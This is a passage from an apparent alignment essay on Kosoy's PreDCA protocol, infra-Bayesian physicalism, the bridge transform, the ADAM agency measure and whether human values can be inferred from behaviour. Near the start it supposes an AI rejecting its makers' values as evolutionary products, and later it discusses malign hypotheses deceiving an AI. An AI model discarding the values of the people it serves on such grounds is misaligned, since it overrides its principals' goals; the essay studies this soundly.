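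The search undermines itself without a stopping point. Yudkowsky's principle is that an effect cannot have more validity than its cause, so if the AI follows the causes back to a universe with no life and no purposes, nothing since then can be valid. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* replies that a principle which eliminates every value also eliminates the reason for applying it. The AI would therefore use the values it already has to decide where to stop. Yudkowsky admits to being "still slightly shaky on this part". The answer is coherent, but it means the designers' choice of initial values largely determines which makers the AI recognises.

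Even if an AI never treats evolution as one of its makers, it might reject human values because evolution produced them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments for doubting human values on these grounds. If you learned that a pill had made you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would lose your reason for the belief, though it might still be true. Some philosophers argue in the same way that natural selection produced our moral values without tracking moral truth. These arguments are very controversial, but an AI could act on one whether or not it is sound. The risk is especially high for an AI whose task is to remove errors from its makers' reasoning, since it already looks for values with bad causes. It might reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts, and then reject special concern for friends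 and family on the same grounds. Dale and Saad doubt that hiding the arguments would work, because the premises are scattered through any large body of text and the AI might infer that someone had removed them. A rule that defers to what the makers want, whatever the origin of their wants, avoids this problem but keeps their prejudices.

### Copying another species' design

Defining an AI's goal by reference to its makers has a clear advantage over using a fixed list of values, because the same code would refer to different people on a different planet. In an online discussion about whether humans could reuse an alien civilisation's aligned AI, one participant pointed out that it depends on how the aliens defined its goal. If they wrote down a list of their own values, including oceans at 60°C, humans who copied the code would get an AI that heated the oceans. If the goal was instead to serve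 the considered values of the living members of "the species that created the AI", humans could copy the design without understanding it and would very probably get a good result.

The participant added the condition that the AI has to learn what its makers want before it acts. The aliens' method for learning this might depend on facts about their planet. If the aliens display their preferences as coloured patterns on their skin, for example, an AI using that method on humans could find no preferences, or could read them from tattoos.

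The word "created" also becomes ambiguous once someone copies the design. The aliens wrote the code and humans built the machine, so the AI will serve the aliens if it looks for whoever thought of its design, and humans if it looks for whoever assembled and started this machine. The same question arises when someone on Earth steals a company's AI and runs a copy. If the AI's goal refers to whoever started the machine, the copy would serve the thief. If it refers to the species, the copy would serve everyone, including the company and the thief.

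## Determining which programs a universe runs

An AI looking for the people who wrote its design, or the people who started the machine, has to find them in a world hypothesis that may describe only particles or fields. AIXI cannot begin this search because nothing in its model represents AIXI itself. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose a theory that addresses both problems by treating people and AIs as computations. Under this theory, a universe contains a person if it runs the program that corresponds to the person's mind, whether on neurons or on anything else. The theory, later renamed Formal Computational Realism, includes a test for which programs a universe runs. Kosoy's alignment protocol, PreDCA, looks for the AI's makers among those programs.

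### A hypothesis about physics and programs

Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, a hypothesis in the physicalist theory describes the universe from outside, with the AI as one part of it. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. An AI like AIXI has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because "all the pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation. In a hypothesis about particles, the same exception would need a very long description, since it would have to describe the camera.

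Each hypothesis covers a physical state, which is the whole history of the universe in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, and a "computational world", which lists an output for every program. The list includes an output even for programs that never finish, which does no harm because nothing physical could contradict it. The AI cannot work out all these outputs, so it is uncertain about them as well as about the physical state. Its beliefs about the outputs are connected to its beliefs about the physical state. For example, if it expects a screen to show the result of a calculation, it learns the result by seeing the screen.

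Kosoy and Appel represent these beliefs with sets of probability distributions, an approach they call infra-Bayesianism. If an AI knows nothing about how a coin is weighted, it can keep every distribution from 0% heads to 100% heads in its set. It then judges each plan by the worst expected result across the set. If plan A wins 10 points on heads and loses 10 on tails, its worst expected result is −10. Plan B, which always wins 1 point, is better by this rule.

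Sets are useful because the AI is smaller than the universe and cannot hold a complete description of it. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits do not. An ordinary Bayesian who wrongly assumes that the odd bits are fair coin flips may fail to learn the rule for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian can make no assumptions about the odd bits and still learn the rule.

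### The bridge transform

A universe runs a program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform formalizes this condition.

Let Γ be the set of computational worlds and Φ the set of physical states. A hypothesis Θ is a set of weightings of pairs (y, x), where y is a computational world and x a physical state. A weighting is like a probability distribution, except that it may sum to less than one. (Θ must also contain all mixtures, limits and smaller versions of its members.) The bridge transform adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational worlds that the physical world leaves open. The result, Br(Θ), contains every weighting of triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

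1. In every triple with positive weight, y belongs to α.
2. Take any function s that turns computational worlds into computational worlds. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The weighting of pairs that remains must belong to Θ.

The second condition varies the outputs of programs while holding the physical state fixed. If α contains two computational worlds, the hypothesis must allow either one with that physical state. According to α, the universe runs a program if every world in α gives the program the same output.

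*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If α contains one world in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, then nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

### Two programs and a lamp

Suppose a universe has two programs, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1. A wire connects P to a lamp, which is on exactly when P outputs 1. Nothing is connected to Q. The AI knows neither output, so its hypothesis allows all four combinations and rules out only a lamp that disagrees with P. The label 01 denotes the computational world in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1.

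Suppose the lamp is off. The set α cannot contain both 00 and 10, because replacing 00 with 10 would give a world where P outputs 1 and the lamp is off, which the hypothesis forbids. It can contain both 00 and 01, since these differ only in Q's output and the lamp is off in either case. The full list is short:

| Lamp | Possible α | Does P run? | Does Q run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | {00, 01} | Yes | No |
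| Off | {00} or {01} | Yes | Yes |
| On | {10, 11} | Yes | No |
| On | {10} or {11} | Yes | Yes |

P runs in every row, as it should. The result for Q is less satisfying, because the transform does not rule out that Q runs, even though nothing depends on it.

A faulty lamp is an intermediate case. Suppose P is the only program, and the lamp is on 90% of the time if P outputs 1 and 20% of the time if P outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 30%, since the lamp is on at least 20% of the time and off at least 10% of the time whatever P outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe does not run P is at most this overlap, so the universe runs P with a probability of at least 70%.

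The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the AI instead gave Q a 50% chance of outputting 1. Changing every 0 from Q into a 1 would raise that chance to 100%, which contradicts the AI's belief, so α could not leave Q open. The test would then count Q as running because the AI had a belief about its output. With a single distribution, the test would always count almost every program as running.

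### How the AI finds itself and what it can value

The AI uses the same test to compare a hypothesis with its observations. For example, to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the AI considers its own program with a red room as the input and the choice of which hand to raise as the output. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand is chosen, the universe runs the AI's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room.

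Someone could also run the AI's program with false memories. An AI that planned for such runs could never trust its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the AI plan only for runs with a continuous past, in which the universe also ran the program at each earlier stage of the remembered history and the program would have taken the actions it remembers.

The outside view weakens the malign hypotheses described earlier, because a physicalist hypothesis locates the AI by its code and doesn't need the long address of a camera. Kosoy and Appel still think that agents in other universes could try to deceive the AI, but they no longer expect the malign hypotheses to be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They suggest that a consensus algorithm could then provide a defence. They argue this informally, without a proof.

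The theory also changes how utility functions are defined, which fills AIXI's gap about goals. They depend only on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. Every agent's utility function therefore refers to the same things, so an AI can adopt a user's utility function without translating it from the user's observations into its own.

It also offers an answer to Soares's diamond problem. The designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and the AI values universes that run the computations describing a world with a lot of diamond. If the AI later adopts a better theory of physics, the definition still refers to the same computations. However, this makes a simulated diamond worth as much as a real one. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that it can be liberating, since it removes the puzzle of what makes a simulation less real. But someone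 who wants a real friend and would not accept a perfect simulation cannot express that preference this way.

### Why the first version could not value preventing suffering

In the lamp example, the transform never rules out that Q runs. Kosoy and Appel prove that this holds in general. If the result allows a set α, it also allows every smaller set that still contains the actual computational world, and smaller sets mean that more programs run. Their reason is that any description of the universe may be incomplete. A theory of quantum fields might leave out some finer structure, which might run programs the theory does not describe.

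An AI that plans for the worst case cannot act on a wish that a program not run. Suppose program Q is a person in agony, worth −10 if it runs and 0 if it does not. If the AI allows Q to run, the result is −10. If it does everything possible to prevent this, the worst case is still −10, because some unseen structure might run Q anyway, so the AI has no reason to intervene. If Q is instead a happy person worth +10, running Q guarantees +10, while not running it has a worst case of 0, so the AI prefers to run it.

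Under the monotonicity principle, running more programs can never make the outcome worse. This implies that destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world can never be bad, however much its inhabitants suffer. A selfish agent has to regard death as the worst thing that can happen to it. But many people think that some lives are worse than no life at all, and most would sacrifice something to prevent torture. In a comment on the original post, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

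Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible response was that humans are not perfect physicalists, and that a theory of human values has to allow for this. They also considered that the mathematics might be wrong, that people who seem to prefer death might be unsure that death is the end, and that we should simply accept the principle. They argued that accepting it might do little practical damage. An AI that followed the principle would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a future worse than that, but those would be the only options only if something had already gone badly wrong.

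They admitted a more worrying case, in which an AI serves several users by giving each a separate world. If Alice's world contains atrocities against a copy of Bob, the AI may not count those atrocities properly. This seems to me a serious weakness, because preventing extreme suffering is one of the things people would most want from a powerful AI.

### The 2025 repair

Ogren's post, which develops mathematics by Kosoy, removes the monotonicity principle by replacing the original operation with a "conservative" bridge transform. The new transform starts from the original result and keeps only the weightings that cannot be moved onto larger sets α, which amounts to assuming that the universe runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires. It then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the second condition again.

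In the lamp example, only the rows with {00, 01} and {10, 11} remain. The hypothesis now implies that P runs and that Q does not. If Q is the person in agony, preventing the agony is worth 0 and allowing it is worth −10, so the AI prevents it. The first version limited a selfish agent with several copies in different situations to caring about its best-off copy, while the new one allows many other ways to weigh the copies.

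The AI can also have a reason to avoid causing harm through its own reasoning. To predict how someone would react to torture, it can use a rough estimate, because a fully detailed simulation would run the person's experience. Ogren notes that too much such caution might stop the AI from learning, and suggests that it could ignore the problem on one trusted computer. That would restore its ability to experiment, but would also permit any suffering there.

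The repair has a drawback. Under the conservative transform, a more specific hypothesis can add possibilities to the result, which never happens under the original. Suppose an AI knows nothing about a program's output or about any link between the program and the physical world. The conservative transform gives the confident result that the universe does not run the program. If the AI then learns that the output is 1, the result changes to say that the universe does run it, a possibility the earlier result had excluded.

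Kosoy and Appel had already considered a very similar repair in 2021. They called it "cheap" and expected it to damage the AI's ability to learn in some way. Ogren agrees that the property is lost and calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. The repair clearly solves the problem about suffering, but it is still unknown whether an AI that uses it can learn well.

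### Programs whose outputs are logically linked

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022) argues that the bridge transform does not find the programs that a universe runs. In its example, one program tries to show that a set of axioms is consistent by searching for a structure that satisfies them. Another tries to show that the same axioms are inconsistent by deriving a contradiction. If either succeeds, the other cannot. The universe runs only the first program, but an AI that understands logic will conclude that if the second had succeeded, the first would have failed and the physical world would have been different. The bridge transform's test therefore counts both programs as running.

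The same thing happens with the lamp. Suppose the AI knows that Q always outputs the opposite of P. Then only the computational worlds 01 and 10 are left, so α must be {01} when the lamp is off and {10} when it is on. Each set gives Q a definite output, so Q counts as running even though there is still no wire to it. The conservative transform doesn't change this, because no larger sets are available.

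Soto concludes that the test finds which outputs the universe has information about, and reports that Kosoy has said the same. A small patch is unlikely to help, because the behaviour follows from the structure of the theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that one can leave out any program whose output follows from the outputs of others, and calculate that output afterwards, without changing the result. Soto thinks a fix would need a theoretical breakthrough, but admits that this is speculative.

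Part of Kosoy's answer is to accept the consequence that if one program is an uploaded human, another program known to have exactly the same outputs is an uploaded human too. Soto responded with a harder case, in which a program simulates a person in a room with a computer. The computer gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the axioms, and the program outputs whether the person screamed. This output is logically linked to the search for a structure, and that search contains no person. The case raises the question of whether running the search brings the person into existence.

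Kosoy replied that it does not, because a real or simulated person in the room would produce many outputs besides the scream. Suppose the person's responses take up a million bits. The search determines only one of them, so the transform does not find the person. Soto accepted this reply. It is a good answer to the worry that a few logical links could create people out of nothing, which matters because the search is supposed to return the AI's makers. But a program still counts as running if the rest of the universe determines all its outputs, which differs from the ordinary meaning of "run".

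A related difficulty is that the result depends on what the AI knows. If its hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the transform always treats that fact as part of the physical world, so two AIs that know different amounts of mathematics may disagree about which programs run. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an AI's knowledge is stored in the AI, which is part of the universe. Once the AI has learned a fact, the universe contains that information. They leave this for future work and note that an AI and its user need to agree about such things to pursue the same goal.

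### Counting copies

The test gives the same answer whether a universe runs a program once or eighty times, since in both cases the world would differ if the program's output did. Kosoy told Filan that this is right because the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers that run the same AI seem to be two copies, whether they are in different rooms or next to each other. But a single server might compute every byte twice to guard against errors, and another might just have thicker wires, so it is hard to say where two copies become one. The theory does treat copies that receive different inputs as separate computations, such as an AI that sees a red room and one that sees a green room.

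The argument shows only that some cases have no clear count. People can disagree about where one hill ends and the next begins and still know that Switzerland has more hills than the Netherlands. Soto raises a more practical objection. Even if Kosoy is right, the users' values may depend on the number of copies, and a protocol built on this theory could then misread what they want. Suppose a company runs a million identical simulations of a person in pain, and an AI could stop all but one. Many people would want it to, but under this theory doing so has no value. If each simulated person saw a slightly different room, the theory would treat them as a million separate computations, and stopping them could matter a great deal.

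No two people alive today have exactly the same experiences, so the rule hardly affects how an AI would treat them. It matters much more for digital minds, which anyone with enough hardware could copy exactly. The rule also helps an AI that is trying to find its makers, because simulators who run a trillion identical copies of the AI gain no more influence over its beliefs than simulators who run one.

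## Determining which programs are agents and what they want

With the bridge transform, an AI can work out which programs a universe runs, but most of them, like those run by clocks and pocket calculators, will not be agents. To find its makers, the AI needs a test for agency, and it also needs a way to infer what each agent wants. Kosoy's protocol does both with one calculation, which searches for a simple utility function on which the program scores much better than chance.

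### Comparing a program with random policies

A policy is a complete rule for acting, with an action for every possible series of observations. Suppose that someone removed a program G from its place in the world and connected a random policy to the same inputs and outputs. If hardly any random policy would do as well as G by some utility function U, then G is good at serving U. Kosoy measures this by

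g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G by U)

Each time the chance of a random match halves, g rises by one. The agency score subtracts the complexity of the utility function:

agency score = g(G | U) − K(U)

The probability that G's utility function is U is proportional to 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)). So a utility function is more likely the better G serves it and the fewer bits it takes to describe.

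Suppose a cleaning robot passes ten junctions, turning left or right at each, and that its 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies are equally likely. The robot ends up at its charger, which is in the kitchen. The lengths in the table are invented, and the three utility functions are the only candidates.

| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Agency score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
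| U₁: reach the charger | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| U₂: reach the kitchen | 32 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| U₃: make exactly these ten turns | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The scores give weights of 2^6 = 64, 2^3 = 8 and 2^0 = 1, and dividing each by their sum, 73, gives the probabilities. U₁ and U₃ fit the robot's behaviour equally well, but U₁ is more probable because U₃ has to list the turns, which cancels its entire gain in g.

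The measure also assumes that agents are competent. Suppose the candidate is "stay as far from the charger as possible", and the robot takes the worst possible route by that standard. Every policy then does at least as well, so g is 0 and the score is negative. The AI would never conclude that the robot wants to avoid the charger but is extremely bad at it. That seems right for a robot, but it matters a good deal for people, who often fail at what they are trying to do.

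### Why long histories break the measure

Each extra choice between two actions doubles the number of policies. If all policies are equally likely, then under the utility function "act exactly as this program acts", g grows by one bit per choice without limit, while K(U) stops growing once the utility function contains the whole program. A reader of a summary of Kosoy's protocol pointed out that the measure would seem to pick this utility function once a person's actions outnumber the bits in a description of their brain.

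Suppose a person's program takes a million bits to describe and the person's actual goal takes 1,000. The person makes mistakes, so each choice adds only 0.9 bits to g under the actual goal. After n choices, the two scores are

actual goal: 0.9n − 1,000

"act exactly as this program acts": n − 1,000,000

After a million choices, the actual goal leads by 899,000 to 0. The other goal overtakes it after about ten million choices, and its lead keeps growing. An AI that adopted the other goal could not help the person, because they already achieve it perfectly.

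The same problem affects the search for agents. A clock with a 100-bit program that has made n choices gets a score of about n − 100, so any simple program that runs for long enough will look like a highly capable agent. The error comes from treating all policies as equally likely. Almost all long policies are random noise, so any regular behaviour looks impressive by comparison.

### Kosoy's repair

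*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure called ADAM, for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, which compares a program with simple policies instead of typical ones. If the agent's beliefs are fixed, the agency of a policy π is the largest value, over all utility functions U, of

(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π by U) − K(U)

This is close to the earlier score with a simplicity prior over policies. If a policy of k bits has probability about 2^(−k), then −log₂ of that probability is about k. Kosoy also lists a variant that draws random policies from such a prior, and does not know whether the two versions always agree up to a constant. The full definition also searches over the agent's beliefs and subtracts their complexity.

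The clock's score drops to about 0, however long it runs. The shortest policy that acts exactly as the clock does is the clock's own, at 100 bits, and the utility function that rewards only this behaviour also takes about 100 bits. For the person, "act exactly as this program acts" scores 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0. If the shortest policy that serves the actual goal equally well takes 400,000 bits, the actual goal scores 399,000.

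If a program could simply "do whatever is best by U", it would need only slightly more bits than U itself, and every score would stay near zero. An earlier version of the measure prevented this by also counting running time and memory. Kosoy later noticed that this was unnecessary, because "best" means best on average under the universal prior, which no program can compute. A program therefore has to approximate the best policy, and a better approximation may need a longer program. AIXI's policy has infinite agency because no computable policy does as well.

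A computable policy cannot score more than its own length, up to a constant, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score depends on how difficult a goal is as well as on whether the policy achieves it. If the cleaning robot could reach its charger by always turning left, a tiny program would do just as well, and reaching the charger would not count toward the robot's score.

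Changing the universal computer shifts the score by at most a constant. This isn't true of an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the result is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the computer. With some choices of computer, even AIXI would repeat one action forever, because its prior gives so much weight to disaster after any other action. ADAM is more stable, but a constant of a few hundred bits could still determine whether something with a low score, such as an insect, counts as an agent.

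ADAM is also as uncomputable as AIXI, and Kosoy presents it as tentative. One open conjecture is that random processes rarely produce agents. A random policy usually has a very long description, but complexity alone isn't a sign of agency, because there is usually no simple goal that only a complex policy could serve.

### Other formal tests for agents

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test that compares two kinds of description of a system. One treats the system as a device and directly specifies which output follows each input. The other treats it as an agent and specifies what it is trying to achieve. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Like Kosoy's measure, this test uses only behaviour and favours short descriptions, but it compares how well the two kinds of description fit rather than comparing the system with other policies.

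Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2022 that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A person who wanted to reach the sea would change direction on learning that the road led elsewhere, whereas a river flows downhill whether or not this takes it to the sea. Applying this test requires experiments, or a model good enough to predict their results. An AI with a complete world hypothesis would have such a model, at least in principle.

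*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. The researcher draws a causal diagram with variables for the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese, then works out how a mouse that wanted cheese would be expected to move and checks how well this predicts the real mouse's movement. The paper gives algorithms for calculating the measure, which make it much more practical than ADAM.

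However, someone has to choose the diagram's variables. The diagram already has a variable for "the mouse's movement", whereas a world hypothesis may contain only particles. Kosoy's theory is meant to bridge this gap by first finding the programs that the particles run. The simpler measures could still serve as approximations once another method had found the candidate agents.

### Whether an agent's behaviour fixes its goal

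Even when a program is clearly an agent, several utility functions may explain its behaviour about equally well. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have a unique utility function, but hoped that a sufficiently capable agent would. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that in the ideal case, where a policy is exactly AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, the two functions must agree near every possible history, apart from a change of scale and zero point like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

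The conjecture was false as first stated. A reader asked about an AI that plays the board game Go, with a utility function that assigns some weird position −1.01 instead of −1, which should not change its winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a general counterexample, in which the two utility functions differ only after an action that the agent never takes. This matters because a powerful AI could bring about situations that its user would never have reached alone, and in those situations the best action may be quite different under the two functions.

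One proposed repair was to consider only utility functions that depend on observations and not on actions. A further counterexample showed that this was not enough. Suppose an agent watches a light, and k is the number of green flashes before the first red one. The two utility functions are

U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k)

U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k)

U₁ and U₂ both increase with k, and under natural assumptions about the prior the same simple policy is best for both. Suppose an AI working for this agent can choose between a guaranteed run of one green flash and a gamble with a 60% chance of three and a 40% chance of none. Under U₁ the guaranteed run is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.525, so the AI should gamble. Under U₂ they are worth about 0.667 and 0.578, so it should take the guaranteed run. The agent's past behavior would not show which choice it wants.

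The counterexample uses a very simple policy with a low agency score, so it doesn't settle whether a highly capable agent has a unique goal. Its proposer suspected that the difficulty would remain for such agents. Kosoy notes that other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

Even a correct version would cover only ideal agents, which need no help. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an AI can accurately infer the goal of a nearly perfect user but has little to improve. It could help a far from perfect user more, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit. Kosoy's preferred solution, which nobody has proved to work, is to give the AI better computing hardware so that it can run calculations the user cannot. In the mathematics, the user and the AI would both approach the ideal, but at different speeds.

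### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

People's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their goals. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study whether an observer can separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the person's complete policy and must infer the reward function and planner that produced it.

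An AI that knows nothing about an agent's planner cannot rule out any reward function from the agent's behaviour. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

The natural remedy, preferring simple explanations, fails. Suppose that every evening Maria sets her alarm for six the next morning so that she can go running, but then turns it off each morning and goes back to sleep. Her policy takes a million bits to describe, though this length and the others in the example are invented.

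| What Maria wants | How she plans | Total length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | She does what Maria does, whatever the goal | 1,000,050 |
| To do exactly what Maria does | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1,000,060 |
| To avoid doing exactly what Maria does | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1,000,070 |
| To be fit | She plans as people do, with a weakness for sleep | 1,020,000 |
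| To be unfit | She plans as people do, but for the opposite of her goal | 1,020,010 |

All five explanations fit everything that Maria does or would do. The first three are degenerate, because they leave either the goal or the planner with no real content. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that such explanations are always among the shortest. An explanation's goal and planner are enough to calculate the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each degenerate explanation consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so it comes close to this minimum. The proof assumes a "natural" programming language, in which these instructions are short.

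The last row follows from a separate result. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only a few bits longer, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what Maria wants from its opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, as in the table. One inconclusive argument for this is that a full account of human planning has to state the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But biases affect behaviour, so they are already part of the policy. A better argument is that people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes. American and Indian observers explain it differently, and some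 people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. This suggests that any particular split contains information that the behaviour does not.

### Kosoy's reply and what remains in dispute

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentions Mindermann and Armstrong's argument and claims the opposite, that an observer can in principle infer a capable agent's goals from its behaviour. They differ because Mindermann and Armstrong add up the lengths of the goal and the planner, while Kosoy compares the length of the goal alone with the length of the shortest policy that would achieve it as well as the agent does.

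Suppose that Maria's goal of being fit takes 1,000 bits, and that the shortest policy that serves it as well as hers takes 400,000. Under ADAM, the five goals in the table score roughly as follows:

- Nothing in particular: 0, because any policy does as well.
- To do exactly what Maria does: 0, because the goal is as long as her policy.
- To avoid doing exactly what Maria does: −1,000,000, because the goal is long and she serves it as badly as possible.
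- To be fit: 399,000.
- To be unfit: −1,000, if she does so badly by this goal that a tiny program does as well.

ADAM thus rules out every degenerate explanation, as well as the reversed goal. This is consistent with the theorem. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planning that behaviour cannot confirm. ADAM makes such an assumption, namely that an agent's real goal is a simple one that the agent serves unusually well. Kosoy's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that no general rule could pick out a sensible goal. Whether this rule picks out the right goal for people remains in dispute.

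Systematic mistakes are the hard cases. Suppose a longer goal, "to be fit, but to sleep late on weekdays", takes 1,200 bits. Maria serves it better than she serves the goal of being fit, so the shortest policy that does as well as she does might rise to 405,000 bits. The longer goal then scores 403,800 and beats the shorter one. The AI would conclude that she values sleeping late. She may, or she may regard it as a failure of will, and her behaviour alone does not show which.

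The essay *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes this problem informally. If the simplest utility function were fitted to human behaviour on the assumption that people are ideal optimisers, it would include confirmation bias, insensitivity to large numbers and the limits of human intelligence as things people want. The essay suggests building known biases into the model of the optimiser, which would keep them out of the utility function. But any bias that psychologists had missed would still end up among the person's values, perhaps permanently. The AI could learn about biases by watching people pursue simple goals that it already knew, but the essay expresses doubt that anyone could collect enough data to be confident of finding them all.

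Kosoy has suggested separating people's mistakes from their goals by looking at how their choices change when they have more time to think. Someone in a hurry might take a homeopathic pill, but choose conventional medicine after working through the results of clinical trials. The goal of recovering explains both choices if the AI also models what the person had time to work out, whereas a fondness for homeopathy explains only the first. This approach is promising, but it would not help with errors that people still make after long reflection. Kosoy also acknowledged that fitting a person's beliefs and goals together risks overfitting, and hoped that the right mathematics would strike a balance.

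### How people infer one another's values

People often guess correctly what others want. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because people rely on shared assumptions that did not come from observation. Armstrong has since argued that human brains have similar mechanisms for empathy, which give similar answers in ordinary situations. Programmers use the same mechanisms without noticing. For example, to train a detector for misleading headlines, they have to choose examples that people click on but do not really want to read, which requires their own judgement of what people want.

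One critic thought that the theorem proved too much, and compared values to the files on a computer. A physical simulation of the computer could be complete without referring to files, and many strange definitions of "file" would be consistent with it, but computers still have files in every useful sense. A rough definition, such as "what the file viewer shows", works fairly well. Values might be roughly defined as what a person's actions serve better than most alternative actions would, which is close to Kosoy's measure.

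The comparison is fair for everyday purposes, but a powerful AI would not leave people in everyday situations. *why we need a theory of human values* observes that people's choices, stated preferences and later regrets usually roughly agree, so any of them can serve as a guide. In extreme situations, all three could conflict. People want an AI to create some of these situations, such as a world without absolute poverty, so keeping the AI away from unfamiliar conditions is not an attractive solution.

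Another response is to look inside the brain. *Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses a method that would find components of preferences in the brain and combine them while respecting the person's preferences about their own preferences. Maria's brain might represent sleeping late as a lapse, which could distinguish between explanations that fit her outward behaviour equally well. The method still needs a rule for which brain states count as preferences. One participant in the discussion rejected any AI that would act on values just because the participant's current models implied them, since those models could rest on bad information or confused philosophy.

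Kosoy's protocol also uses more than outward behaviour, since the AI would find the program that a person's brain runs and so know what the person would do in situations that never arose. That knowledge alone does not avoid the theorem, which already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. But Kosoy speculates that a later version of ADAM might treat part of a person's inner life as inputs and outputs, so that thinking "I should get up" would count as behaviour too.

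### Whether values can be discovered like physical laws

Kosoy had defended the basic idea in an earlier online exchange with Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. Taylor doubted that a formal procedure could extract human values, because it would need a detailed model of human imperfections. Kosoy answered by imagining a species of intelligent aliens who cooperate fully with human researchers. After generations of work, thousands of brilliant people would presumably come to understand what the aliens value, and they could then do the same for a second species and a third. This resembles the discovery of physical laws, which universal induction describes mathematically, so Kosoy concluded that a mathematical description of discovering values should exist too. Otherwise, only those who hold certain values could know them, and no human could understand another.

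Christiano questioned whether people have definite values to discover. He did not think his own behaviour fitted a fixed ranking of outcomes. A person might consist of several interacting processes with different preferences, or have preferences that change over time and depend on the options available. Reflection might also lead the same person to different conclusions depending on the order in which they encountered the arguments. Kosoy replied that people call some of their own choices stupid, which makes sense only if they were trying and failing to achieve something.

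Kosoy and Christiano argued over the example of a committee. Kosoy showed that if the members bargain efficiently, the committee behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utility functions, which an observer could infer. Christiano objected that real committees have not reached an efficient compromise, so an observer would have to work out how the members would settle their differences. He did not see how to do this without modelling their deliberation. If a person resembles a committee, inferring that person's values raises the same problem.

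Kosoy later answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. Kosoy compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison justifies starting with a simple model of people as agents, but it does not show that the model is accurate enough for an AI that optimises hard. Kosoy leaves open the possibility of extending the theory to people with conflicting or changing goals.

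Taylor's other objection was that a procedure for extracting values gives no feedback when it is wrong. Researchers can test a short-term prediction of someone's behaviour against what the person does, but if they extract the wrong values, later observations might never reveal the mistake. They would therefore have to get a large part of cognitive science right at the first attempt. Mindermann and Armstrong's result strengthens this objection. All five explanations of Maria's behaviour predict the same actions, so even unlimited data would not count against the wrong ones. Asking her does not help either, because her answers are part of her behaviour and every explanation predicts them.

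The comparison with physics is weakest here, because physicists can discard a bad theory when its predictions fail, but a bad theory of what an agent wants may predict perfectly. Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard and suggested having a superhuman but safe mathematical system calculate how an extracted utility function ranks simple scenarios. If the function ranked a world of paperclips above a world of flourishing people, the designers would know that something had gone wrong. Kosoy admitted that this would work only for fairly simple scenarios and would leave plenty of room for errors elsewhere. There, the designers would have to rely on their reasons for trusting the extraction rule.

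## Finding and assisting the agents that made the AI

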